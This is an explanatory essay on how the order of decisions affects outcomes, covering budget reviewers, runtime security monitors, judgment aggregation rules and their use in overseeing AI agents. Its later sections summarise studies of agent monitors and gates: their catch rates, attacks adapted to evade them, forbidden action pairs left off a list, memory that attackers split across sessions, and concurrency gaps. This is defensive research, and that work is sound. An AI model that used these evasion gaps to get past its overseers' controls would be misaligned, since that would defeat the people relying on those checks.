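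The order of decisions still determines which permitted set of actions the reviewer approves. For example, suppose a department may spend at most 10 and receives requests for 6, 5 and 4.

| Order of requests | Accepted | Refused | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4; or 6, 4, 5; or 4, 6, 5 | 6 and 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5, 6, 4; or 5, 4, 6; or 4, 5, 6 | 5 and 4 | 6 | 9 |

The request for 4 always passes, and so does whichever of the other two comes first. A reviewer without memory would approve all three in any order, for a total of 15.

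The order can matter much more than this. If one request is for 10 and ten others are for 1 each, approving the large request first leaves too little for any of the others. If even one small request is approved first, too little is left for the large one. The amount left unspent is easier to limit. The reviewer refuses a request only if it is larger than what remains, so if no request exceeds 2, a department that has had a request refused has less than 2 left.

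### When the order makes no difference

In many rulebooks, any part of a permitted set of actions is also permitted. A spending cap has this property, because dropping a request never breaks the cap. So does a list of actions that must not occur together. With such a rulebook, the order of decisions changes the result exactly when some forbidden combination consists of steps that are each permitted alone.

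To prove this, first assume that no combination of steps that are each permitted alone is forbidden. The reviewer never accepts a step that is forbidden alone, because any set that contains it has a forbidden part. The reviewer's list therefore contains only steps that are permitted alone. Adding another such step produces a combination that is permitted by assumption, so the reviewer accepts the step. In every order, the reviewer accepts exactly the steps that are permitted alone.

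Suppose such a combination exists. Removing steps from it one at a time, for as long as the remainder is still forbidden, leaves a forbidden combination whose smaller parts are all permitted. It has at least two steps, since each step is permitted alone. Let s be one of these steps. If s comes first, the reviewer accepts it. If the other steps in the combination come first and s comes next, the reviewer accepts the others and refuses s. That refusal is final, because the list only grows and would still contain the other steps. So whether s is accepted depends on the order.

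The reduced combination plays the same role here as a minimal inconsistent set does in List's theory. In the spending example, it consists of the requests for 6 and 5.

Under rulebooks of this kind, memory makes no difference if every forbidden combination includes a step that is forbidden on its own, because reviewers with and without memory then accept exactly the steps that are permitted alone. Memory therefore improves the result only where it also makes the result depend on the order.

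The proof needs the assumption about parts. Suppose a report may be sent only if someone has checked it. Checking is permitted alone, sending alone is not, and doing both is permitted. No forbidden combination consists only of steps that are permitted alone, but the order still matters. If the agent proposes the check first, the reviewer approves both steps. If it proposes sending first, the reviewer refuses that step and approves only the check, though the agent can propose sending again afterward.

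### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

A more general result from computer security covers sequences of steps that may never end. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program run and can only halt it can enforce only *safety properties*. Here, a safety property is a rule that some specified bad thing never happens. Any violation is visible after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can undo it.

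The argument is based on the information available to such a monitor. It observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run separately. It cannot observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject a forbidden beginning even if a later step could correct it. If the monitor halts a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file yet. To enforce a spending cap, it would need to keep a running total.

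A safety property requires every *beginning* of a permitted run to be permitted, but other parts of the run need not be. The rule about reviewing a report before sending it meets this requirement, even though it forbids sending the report without reviewing it first.

Several important kinds of rule fall outside what a halting monitor can enforce:

- *A customer who pays must eventually receive the service.* However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so no finite run proves a violation. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver.
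- *Messages must not reveal a secret.* Whether a message reveals something depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and one run cannot show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as sending nothing after reading the secret, but it will then block harmless messages too.
- *Nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource.* This is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop the clock. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it.

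### Duties that nobody carries out

An AI agent can leave a system unsafe without proposing any objectionable step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies *unfulfilled obligations*, which are safety-critical actions that a task required and the agent never took. For example, an agent may have a good reason to use a secret key but leave it exposed afterward. In one real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login of a backup program. It stopped once its tests passed and never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working.

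Such omissions were common in a benchmark that tests whether agents' code both works and is secure. Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 56.92% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Another language model assigned these labels, and the two categories can overlap, since a login system without an expiry check is both missing a check and insecure. Because the benchmark looks for security flaws, these rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

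A reviewer can't block an omission directly, but it can refuse to let the agent finish until a required step is done. "Do not finish while the key is still there" is a safety property, provided that finishing counts as a step the reviewer can block. "Delete the key eventually" isn't, because the agent could always delete it later. Even with the first rule, the agent may still crash or run forever with the key in place.

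Feng and colleagues tested a gentler version on 186 coding tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, a guard model listed the obligations it classed as unmet, and the agent could then keep working. The number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 12 (6.5%) to 28 (15.1%). Asking the agent to recheck its work for safety problems, without the list, raised the rate to only 8.1%. With the guard's list, 22 of the 50 working solutions were still insecure.

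The main difficulty is identifying the unfulfilled obligations. In 120 runs with 339 of them, the best of 14 existing models found 48.97%, and none produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs. The guard that Feng and colleagues trained found 57.52% and produced a complete and correct list for 21.67% of the runs. It also reported obligations in about 11% of runs that had none.

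Five models found an average of 42.82% of obligations when the earliest one had arisen within the last four actions, but only 25.48% when more than sixteen actions had followed it. Recording each obligation as it arises may therefore work better than reconstructing the list at the end, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Steps that are acceptable only if another follows

A reviewer who remembers earlier steps still turns down some good plans, as does a reviewer who judges the value of each step. For example, if the rules forbid leaving an open hole in the ground, the reviewer must refuse digging the foundations of a house, even though the finished house would be allowed.

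Sometimes the reviewer can hold steps back until the rest arrive. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that a monitor with this power can enforce more than safety properties. The monitor lets the program continue as if each action had taken effect, and releases the actions once they form a permitted sequence. Database transactions work similarly, so a bank transfer either debits one account and credits the other or does neither. The method can also enforce a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit, because the monitor holds back every action until the audit comes.

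Holding back actions fails when the program needs an action's real effect to continue. For example, a program can't receive a reply to an email that the monitor is still holding. The monitor also can't release the held actions until everything so far satisfies the rule. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last one could obey this rule forever, but one resource would always be open, so the monitor could never release the actions.

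If steps can't be held back, the reviewer can check whether the accepted steps could still become a permitted plan, rather than whether they are permitted now. This lets the foundations through, but the guarantee fails if the house is never built. To restore it, the reviewer needs a reliable way to complete the plan or undo it, such as a deposit from the builder that would pay for filling the hole.

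Looking ahead can also improve the use of a budget. If a request for 5 arrives first and the reviewer expects requests for 6 and 4 to follow, refusing the 5 lets the department spend 10 instead of 9, provided both later requests arrive. If the request for 6 never arrives, the department spends only 4. The benefit therefore depends on how well the reviewer can predict later requests.

### What memory adds in tests of AI agents

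The clearest measurement comes from Hossain and colleagues, who built a monitor to supply the facts shown in their approval prompts. It records what each tool call did and which sources went into each file. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied none of the text. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the action's effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When used as a gate, it blocks any action marked "violation" or "unknown" without asking anyone.

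They tested the gate on two small language models, with 120 attacked runs and 120 legitimate runs in each condition.

| | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no gate | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gate | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, no gate | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B, gate | 7 | 106 |

The full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, or 86.2%. It caught 48 when the links between files and their sources were removed, and 16, or 20%, when it had no accumulated record at all. The gate without memory still reduced the first model's unsafe effects from 52 to 31, so memory accounts for slightly more than half of the full reduction.

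These results depend on a complete record. When part of the log was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations. The gate blocked every "unknown", so few unsafe effects got through, but the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate runs. When attacks were adapted to evade the monitor, it caught 60. The test cases were variations on 24 attack templates, so they cover a narrower range than the same number of independent cases would.

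A cruder memory can also work, but with greater drawbacks. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that remembers only which kinds of action an agent has taken in a session. It refuses any action that would complete a combination on a forbidden list, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages outside the organisation. Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list covers every such outcome and the system checks actions one at a time.

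With the full list, none of the 544 data-stealing attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded, but with one pair missing, 39.9% did. In a separate test, the whole system lowered the agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. The memory ends with the session, so an attacker can read documents in one session and send them in the next.

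Each pair on such a list consists of steps that are allowed separately but forbidden together, so the order condition applies. An agent that reads the confidential documents first can no longer send the message, and vice versa.

### Two agents and the last credit

A reviewer with memory can still let spending exceed a cap when several agents draw on the same budget. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each try to transfer 1 credit. The system checks both requests before it carries out either. Each check correctly finds room for one more credit, so both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. The proof that a reviewer with memory never exceeds a cap doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that the reviewer updates the list before considering the next step.

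In a stress test with 256 transfers and a budget that allowed 50, an average of about 80 went through when the system separated the check from the transfer. Exactly 50 went through when it protected the budget from the start of each check until the transfer finished. Protecting the budget this way gives the same result as handling the requests one by one in some order, so which agent gets the last credit still depends on timing.

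When a person takes time to approve a request, the gap gets longer, and other transfers may use up the budget in the meantime. The system can check again after the person answers, but in Peng and Wu's test, which had a competing transfer for every pending one, every approval came too late. When the system reserved the credit while the person decided, no approval came too late. However, this rejects the competing transfer immediately, which is a waste if the person then says no.

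### When a wider permission blocks a workflow

Remembering which permissions an agent has used up creates another order effect. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. For each request, the system uses the first permission on the list that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file.

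| Requests | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| Delete B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Delete A twice | Second refused | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission, leaving none for deleting B. The looser rule blocks a legitimate workflow, allows a forbidden one, and makes the order matter where it didn't before. Testing the change only by deleting B and then A would reveal none of these problems.

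Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a revision preserves every workflow that worked before. They tried it on 51 revisions they had designed themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certified revision isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old workflow but also allows a second email that the user may not have wanted.

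Better bookkeeping cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose one single-use permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the first request is for A. If the system uses the first permission, a later request for B will fail. If it uses the second, a later request for C will fail. The two permissions could cover either pair of requests, but the system has to choose a permission for A before the next request arrives. Shivakumar and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by Barth and Mitchell on digital licences. It applies to any system that must assign each request to a permission immediately, cannot change the assignment later and has no advance notice of the agent's next request.

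## Which procedures give the same result in every order?

Unanimity and rule by one person give the same result in every order. Methods that collect all the votes before settling any question also do, except when there are ties. Ordinary majority voting does too if the members' disagreements fall along a single scale. By List's impossibility theorem, a group can avoid the effect of order only by giving up equal weight for its members, their freedom to hold any consistent views, a decision on every question, or a separate count of the votes on each question.

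### Demanding more agreement

Under unanimity, a group accepts a proposition only if every member does, so it may leave some questions undecided. If all the members accept certain propositions, they also all accept whatever follows from them, so any later decision forced by an earlier one is a decision the members would have made anyway.

All three members of the government oppose the tax rise and agree that three spending increases would require it, so the government settles those two points the same way in any order. It makes no decision on education, health or defence because each has only two supporters. It therefore approves no increases, although every member wanted two. List warns that such a group is prone to stalemate because each member has a veto.

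A threshold below unanimity prevents contradictory results if it exceeds n − n/z, where n is the number of members and z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. With three members and a z of 4, the limit is 2.25, so this government would need unanimity. With ten members and the same z, the limit is 7.5, so eight votes are enough.

Suppose two of the ten members oppose the education increase, two others oppose the health increase and two more oppose the defence increase. These six also oppose the tax rise. The remaining four want all three increases and the tax rise to pay for them. Each spending increase then has eight votes in favour, while the tax rise has four for and six against.

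With a threshold of eight, no order leads this government to refuse the tax rise, because only six members want to refuse it. The order still affects the result, but less strongly. If spending comes first, the three increases pass and the government must accept a tax rise that only four members support. If taxes come first, neither side reaches eight votes, and the government then approves the three increases without deciding how to pay for them. The threshold also lets any three members block a decision.

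List first derived a safe threshold from the number of questions on the agenda. Dietrich and List later showed that the threshold depends on z, the largest number of questions in any minimal conflict. For a budget with twenty questions and at most four in any minimal conflict, this lowers the requirement from more than 95% of the votes to more than 75%.

### Members who line up from left to right

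Majority voting gives the same result in every order if the members can line up so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. List calls this *unidimensional alignment* and illustrates it with a five-member government that faces the same spending decisions. Its members line up by how much they want to spend.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Votes for |
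|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More for education | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| More for health | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| More for defence | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Raise taxes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |

C stands in the middle of the line, so any majority that forms on one side must include C. The majority verdicts therefore match C's views, and they are consistent because C is. Whatever order the proposals are decided in, the government increases spending on education and health and rejects the other two. With an even number of members, the two in the middle take C's place, and the group leaves a question open only when those two disagree, which ties the vote.

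The three members of the original government cannot line up this way, because each of the three spending increases has a different lone opponent. A lone opponent must stand at an end of the line, and the line has only two ends.

Members can disagree about policy and still be aligned, but they must agree on the scale along which they differ, such as the size of the state, and each question must divide them at some point on that scale. List distinguishes between finding that a group's views happen to line up and forbidding views that do not. He calls the second the coercive solution. He leaves open how often the views of real groups line up.

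### Letting one person decide

If member 1 decides everything, the government increases spending on education and health, whatever the order of decisions. Member 2 would choose education and defence, and member 3 health and defence. Nobody else's views count, however, and the result is the same in every order only if the person in charge has consistent views.

Dividing the questions among specialists does not have the same effect. Suppose member 1 decides on education, member 2 on defence, member 3 on health, and any one of them on taxes. Each specialist approves the increase in their own area, but whoever decides on taxes refuses to raise them, which recreates the original contradiction.

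### Choosing the outcome with the most agreement

The remaining way to get the same result in every order is to count the votes on all the questions together. Under the *median rule*, every member answers every question before the group settles any of them. The group then chooses the consistent outcome that matches the largest number of individual answers. The three members of the government each answer on four proposals, so the group compares each consistent outcome with twelve answers.

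| Outcome | Individual answers matched |
|---|---|
| Any two increases, no tax rise | 8 |
| Any one increase, no tax rise | 7 |
| All three increases and a tax rise | 6 |
| No increases, no tax rise | 6 |

Giving more money to three programmes instead of two matches one more answer on spending but three fewer on taxes. The median rule therefore never produces the tax rise, which sequential majority voting produces in six of the 24 orders. However, the median rule leaves a three-way tie over which two programmes get more money.

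*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) notes that the median rule has several names in the literature. When the questions are about how to rank a set of options, it is called the Kemeny rule. Nehring and colleagues compare it with related rules that also choose an outcome close to the voters' views but give large disagreements more or less weight. Of these rules, only the median rule always follows the majority when the majority verdicts are consistent, except in the simplest problems. Plurality voting, which picks the most common complete view, can go against a consistent majority. In their inheritance tax example, it would choose a rate of 50% because 45% of the population want that rate, although the other 55% want a lower one.

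Taking the median answer to each question separately can produce contradictions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median forecasts are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. If the panel settles those two first, it must lower its GDP forecast. If it settles the number of workers and GDP first, it must raise output per worker to about €112,000. Comparing complete forecasts instead requires a measure of distance between them, so the panel has to decide how to weigh an error in euros against an error in workers.

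### Settling the largest majorities first

The *ranked-agenda rule* also starts by collecting every vote. It then goes through the verdicts from most to least popular and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. This is the priority-to-the-past rule, except that the size of each majority determines the order, so no chair can change it.

The government first rejects the tax rise, which all three members oppose. The three spending increases have two votes each, so any two can pass and the third then fails. The ranked-agenda and median rules always give the same results on this agenda, because overriding one majority is enough to remove the contradiction and both rules override the smallest.

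These procedures can disagree when one strong majority conflicts with several weaker ones. The story below takes its votes from an example in Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016). Seventeen residents are discussing a village festival and a leaking library roof. Six want a festival with a band and fireworks, and the roof repaired. Four want the same festival but no repair. Seven want only the repair.

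| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a festival with a band | 10 | 7 |
| Hold a festival with fireworks | 10 | 7 |
| Repair the roof | 13 | 4 |
| Hold a festival and repair the roof | 6 | 11 |

Under the ranked-agenda rule, the village first agrees to repair the roof, then agrees not to do both, so it must give up the festival. Under the median rule, it does everything, because that matches 39 individual answers (10 + 10 + 13 + 6), while repairing the roof alone matches 38.

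Both rules always select from the Condorcet set, so some order of majority votes could have led to the same result. Under these rules, though, no one chooses the order.

### Ties, false votes and the choice of questions

The median rule's result can still depend on which questions are asked. If the village had not asked about fireworks, repairing the roof alone would match 31 answers and doing everything would match only 29, so the median rule would drop the festival. A festival supporter could therefore change the result by adding a second, similar question. The ranked-agenda rule gives the same result with or without the fireworks question.

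The choice of questions also matters when the majority verdicts are consistent but combine into a plan that most voters rank last. The rules can account for a connection between steps only if the ballot includes it. In the town with the pool and the tennis court, each facility has three supporters out of five, and building both is possible. Under both rules the town therefore builds both, although four of the five voters rank that last. If the ballot also includes whether to avoid building both, four voters say yes, and under either rule the town builds only one.

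The chair regains some influence when verdicts tie. Slavkovik explains that the ranked-agenda rule gives several possible results whenever equally popular verdicts conflict. A group can break these ties with a list that ranks all the possible outcomes in advance. Whoever writes the government's list can choose which spending increase fails, but cannot impose the tax rise.

Members can still gain from false votes. If the government breaks its tie in favour of education and health, member 3 can secure the defence increase under either rule by voting against health. The same false vote works when the government decides in sequence.

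*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) reports that when the median rule is used to combine rankings of up to three options, with suitable tie-breaking, no voter can bring the result closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. This guarantee fails with four or more options. Even then, a false ranking that improves the result for the voter on some pairs of options always makes it worse for them on at least one other pair.

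Some rules also prevent answers on one part of an agenda from affecting the result on an unrelated part. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, imagine people labelling one photograph that may show Paris and another that may show Rome. Under the median and ranked-agenda rules, a false answer about the first cannot affect the label on the second. A rule that minimises the distance to the most dissatisfied member lacks this property.

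Computation can also be a problem. The government has only 15 consistent budgets to compare, but forty yes-or-no questions can have more than a trillion combinations of answers. Slavkovik considers such rules computationally demanding in general, though she notes that people have found good methods for other hard problems in logic. With a fixed way to break ties, the ranked-agenda rule goes through the list only once and checks each verdict for consistency.

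### Letting logic fix the order

A group can also accept that the order matters and refuse to let anyone choose it. One common principle is to settle premises before conclusions. In the contract case, the court would decide obligation and conduct, in either order, before liability. The verdict would still depend on the order, because starting with liability would reverse it.

It also needs a clear distinction between premises and conclusions, which the government's decisions lack. If the programmes are the premises and their cost determines the tax rate, the government raises taxes against the wishes of every member. If the available revenue is the premise and the programmes must fit within it, the government rejects the tax rise and drops a programme.

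Even where the direction is clear, the level of detail can change the result. Suppose a job requires a language, either French or Spanish, and a degree, either in law or in economics. One interviewer accepts the candidate's French and law degree, another accepts their Spanish and economics degree, and a third accepts none of these. If the panel votes on the four qualifications separately, each fails by two votes to one and the candidate is rejected. If it votes on "a language" and "a degree", both pass by two votes to one and the candidate qualifies. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this pattern in *Democracy and Argument* and call premise-based voting unstable.

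When preferences are linked, Lang and Xia (2009) propose deciding each issue after the ones it depends on, in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*. Their example is a group that must agree on a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine. With six choices for each, there are 1,296 possible menus, far too many to rank, but people can easily choose a wine once they know the main course.

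The method requires a single order that suits every voter in this way. If several orders do, honest voters reach the same result in all of them, because each vote depends only on decisions that come earlier in every one of those orders.

The result can change when people vote on a proposal before the one it depends on. Suppose most voters want better roads in any case but would accept a tax rise only if the roads are improved. If they vote on the roads first, both proposals pass. If they vote on the tax first and doubt that the road proposal will pass, they reject the tax and then approve the roads without it.

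When issues depend on each other in both directions, Lang and Xia let voters decide them together. In the town with the pool and the tennis court, voters would compare four options. A pool alone beats a court alone by three votes to two, both facilities by four to one, and neither by five to zero, so it wins under a method that picks the option that beats every other. Deciding issues together is practical only when few of them are linked in this way.

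Lang and Xia also find that their method does not always keep the good properties of the votes it combines. Even if the group chooses efficiently on every issue, all voters can prefer some other complete result to the one they get. A suitable order also doesn't protect voters who look ahead and vote strategically. Xia and colleagues found some of their worst cases among preferences that allow such an order.

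### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

If a question has a right answer, a group can also choose its procedure by how likely it is to give that answer. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares *premise-based voting*, in which the group votes on each reason and derives the verdict from those votes, with *conclusion-based voting*, in which members vote only on the verdict. The paper's example is a university department that should grant tenure, a permanent post, only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research.

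Suppose there are three voters, each with a 60% chance of judging either quality correctly, and candidates have a 50% chance of meeting each standard. All these chances are independent. A majority then judges one quality correctly with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Premise-based voting grants tenure to a deserving candidate only if the majorities on both qualities are right, which has a probability of 0.648² ≈ 0.42. Under conclusion-based voting, a single voter supports a deserving candidate with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so the chance of a majority in favour is

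0.36³ + 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 ≈ 0.295.

The same method gives the other results.

| | Voting on the reasons | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving candidates who get tenure | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| Undeserving candidates who are refused | 80.7% | 88.0% |
| Correct decisions overall | 71.0% | 73.4% |

Voting on the verdict is slightly more accurate here because it leads to more refusals, and three quarters of the candidates do not deserve tenure. Refusing everyone would be right 75% of the time, more often than either procedure.

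Voting on the verdict loses its advantage when the voters are more accurate or the group is larger. If each voter is right 80% of the time, voting on the reasons is correct in 90.1% of cases and voting on the verdict in 89.1%. With 101 voters who are right 60% of the time, the figures are about 98% and 75%. In the larger group, voting on the verdict almost never grants tenure, because even a deserving candidate can expect support from only 36% of voters.

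Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based voting is always more likely to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. If a majority of members judge both qualities correctly, then a majority judges each quality correctly. The reverse need not hold, because the two correct majorities can consist of different people. Premise-based voting also puts the group's reasons on record, so others can challenge them.

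These results assume honest votes. In the contract case, judge 2 accepts that there was an obligation but believes the defendant is not liable. Judge 2 can prevent a finding of liability by voting against the obligation anyway. Conclusion-based voting removes this opportunity. This method may also suit a group that fears wrongful approvals more than wrongful refusals, as long as the group can accept how many good candidates it turns away.

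### What a single overseer can use

A single overseer has no votes to count, so thresholds, alignment and the choice between voting on reasons and voting on verdicts do not apply. Having one person decide removes the effect of order only if that person's dispositions are complete and consistent.

The person with conflicting views about national service could also judge all five claims at once, by looking for a consistent set that gives up as few as possible. They need to give up only one, either the claim that young people should be free to decide their own life plans or the claim that this freedom would make national service unjustifiable. Either way, they conclude that national service is justifiable. If they are surest of the two claims about freedom, a version of the ranked-agenda rule that starts with the strongest convictions leads to the opposite conclusion. Neither method depends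 on the order in which the claims came up, but the person still has to choose between the two methods.

An automated overseer can consist of several programs that vote, and Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of AI agents as a use for their theory. A threshold of eight out of ten works for programs as it does for people, provided each program's answers are consistent with one another. A program that judges each step without seeing the other steps may give inconsistent answers. The accuracy figures for the tenure votes also depend on the voters making independent errors. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, so a majority of them may not be much more accurate than one.

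Judging everything at once also requires all the steps to be known. The department with a budget of 10 and requests for 6, 5 and 4 could wait until all three arrive and then choose the combination that uses the most money. It would approve 6 and 4 regardless of which request came first. It could also sort the requests by size before considering them, although starting with the smallest would approve 4 and 5 instead. Neither method works when an AI agent needs an answer before it can propose its next step. Even a reviewer who remembers the earlier steps has to judge each new one when it is proposed.

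Ordering steps by what they depend on is easier to apply to an agent. Software can block a report from being sent until someone has checked it, without information about the rest of the plan. But this method doesn't determine which step to decide first when two steps exclude each other, as when accepting a step worth 1 makes a step worth 100 useless. Neither depends on the other, so the overseer has to compare complete plans to be sure of choosing the better one.
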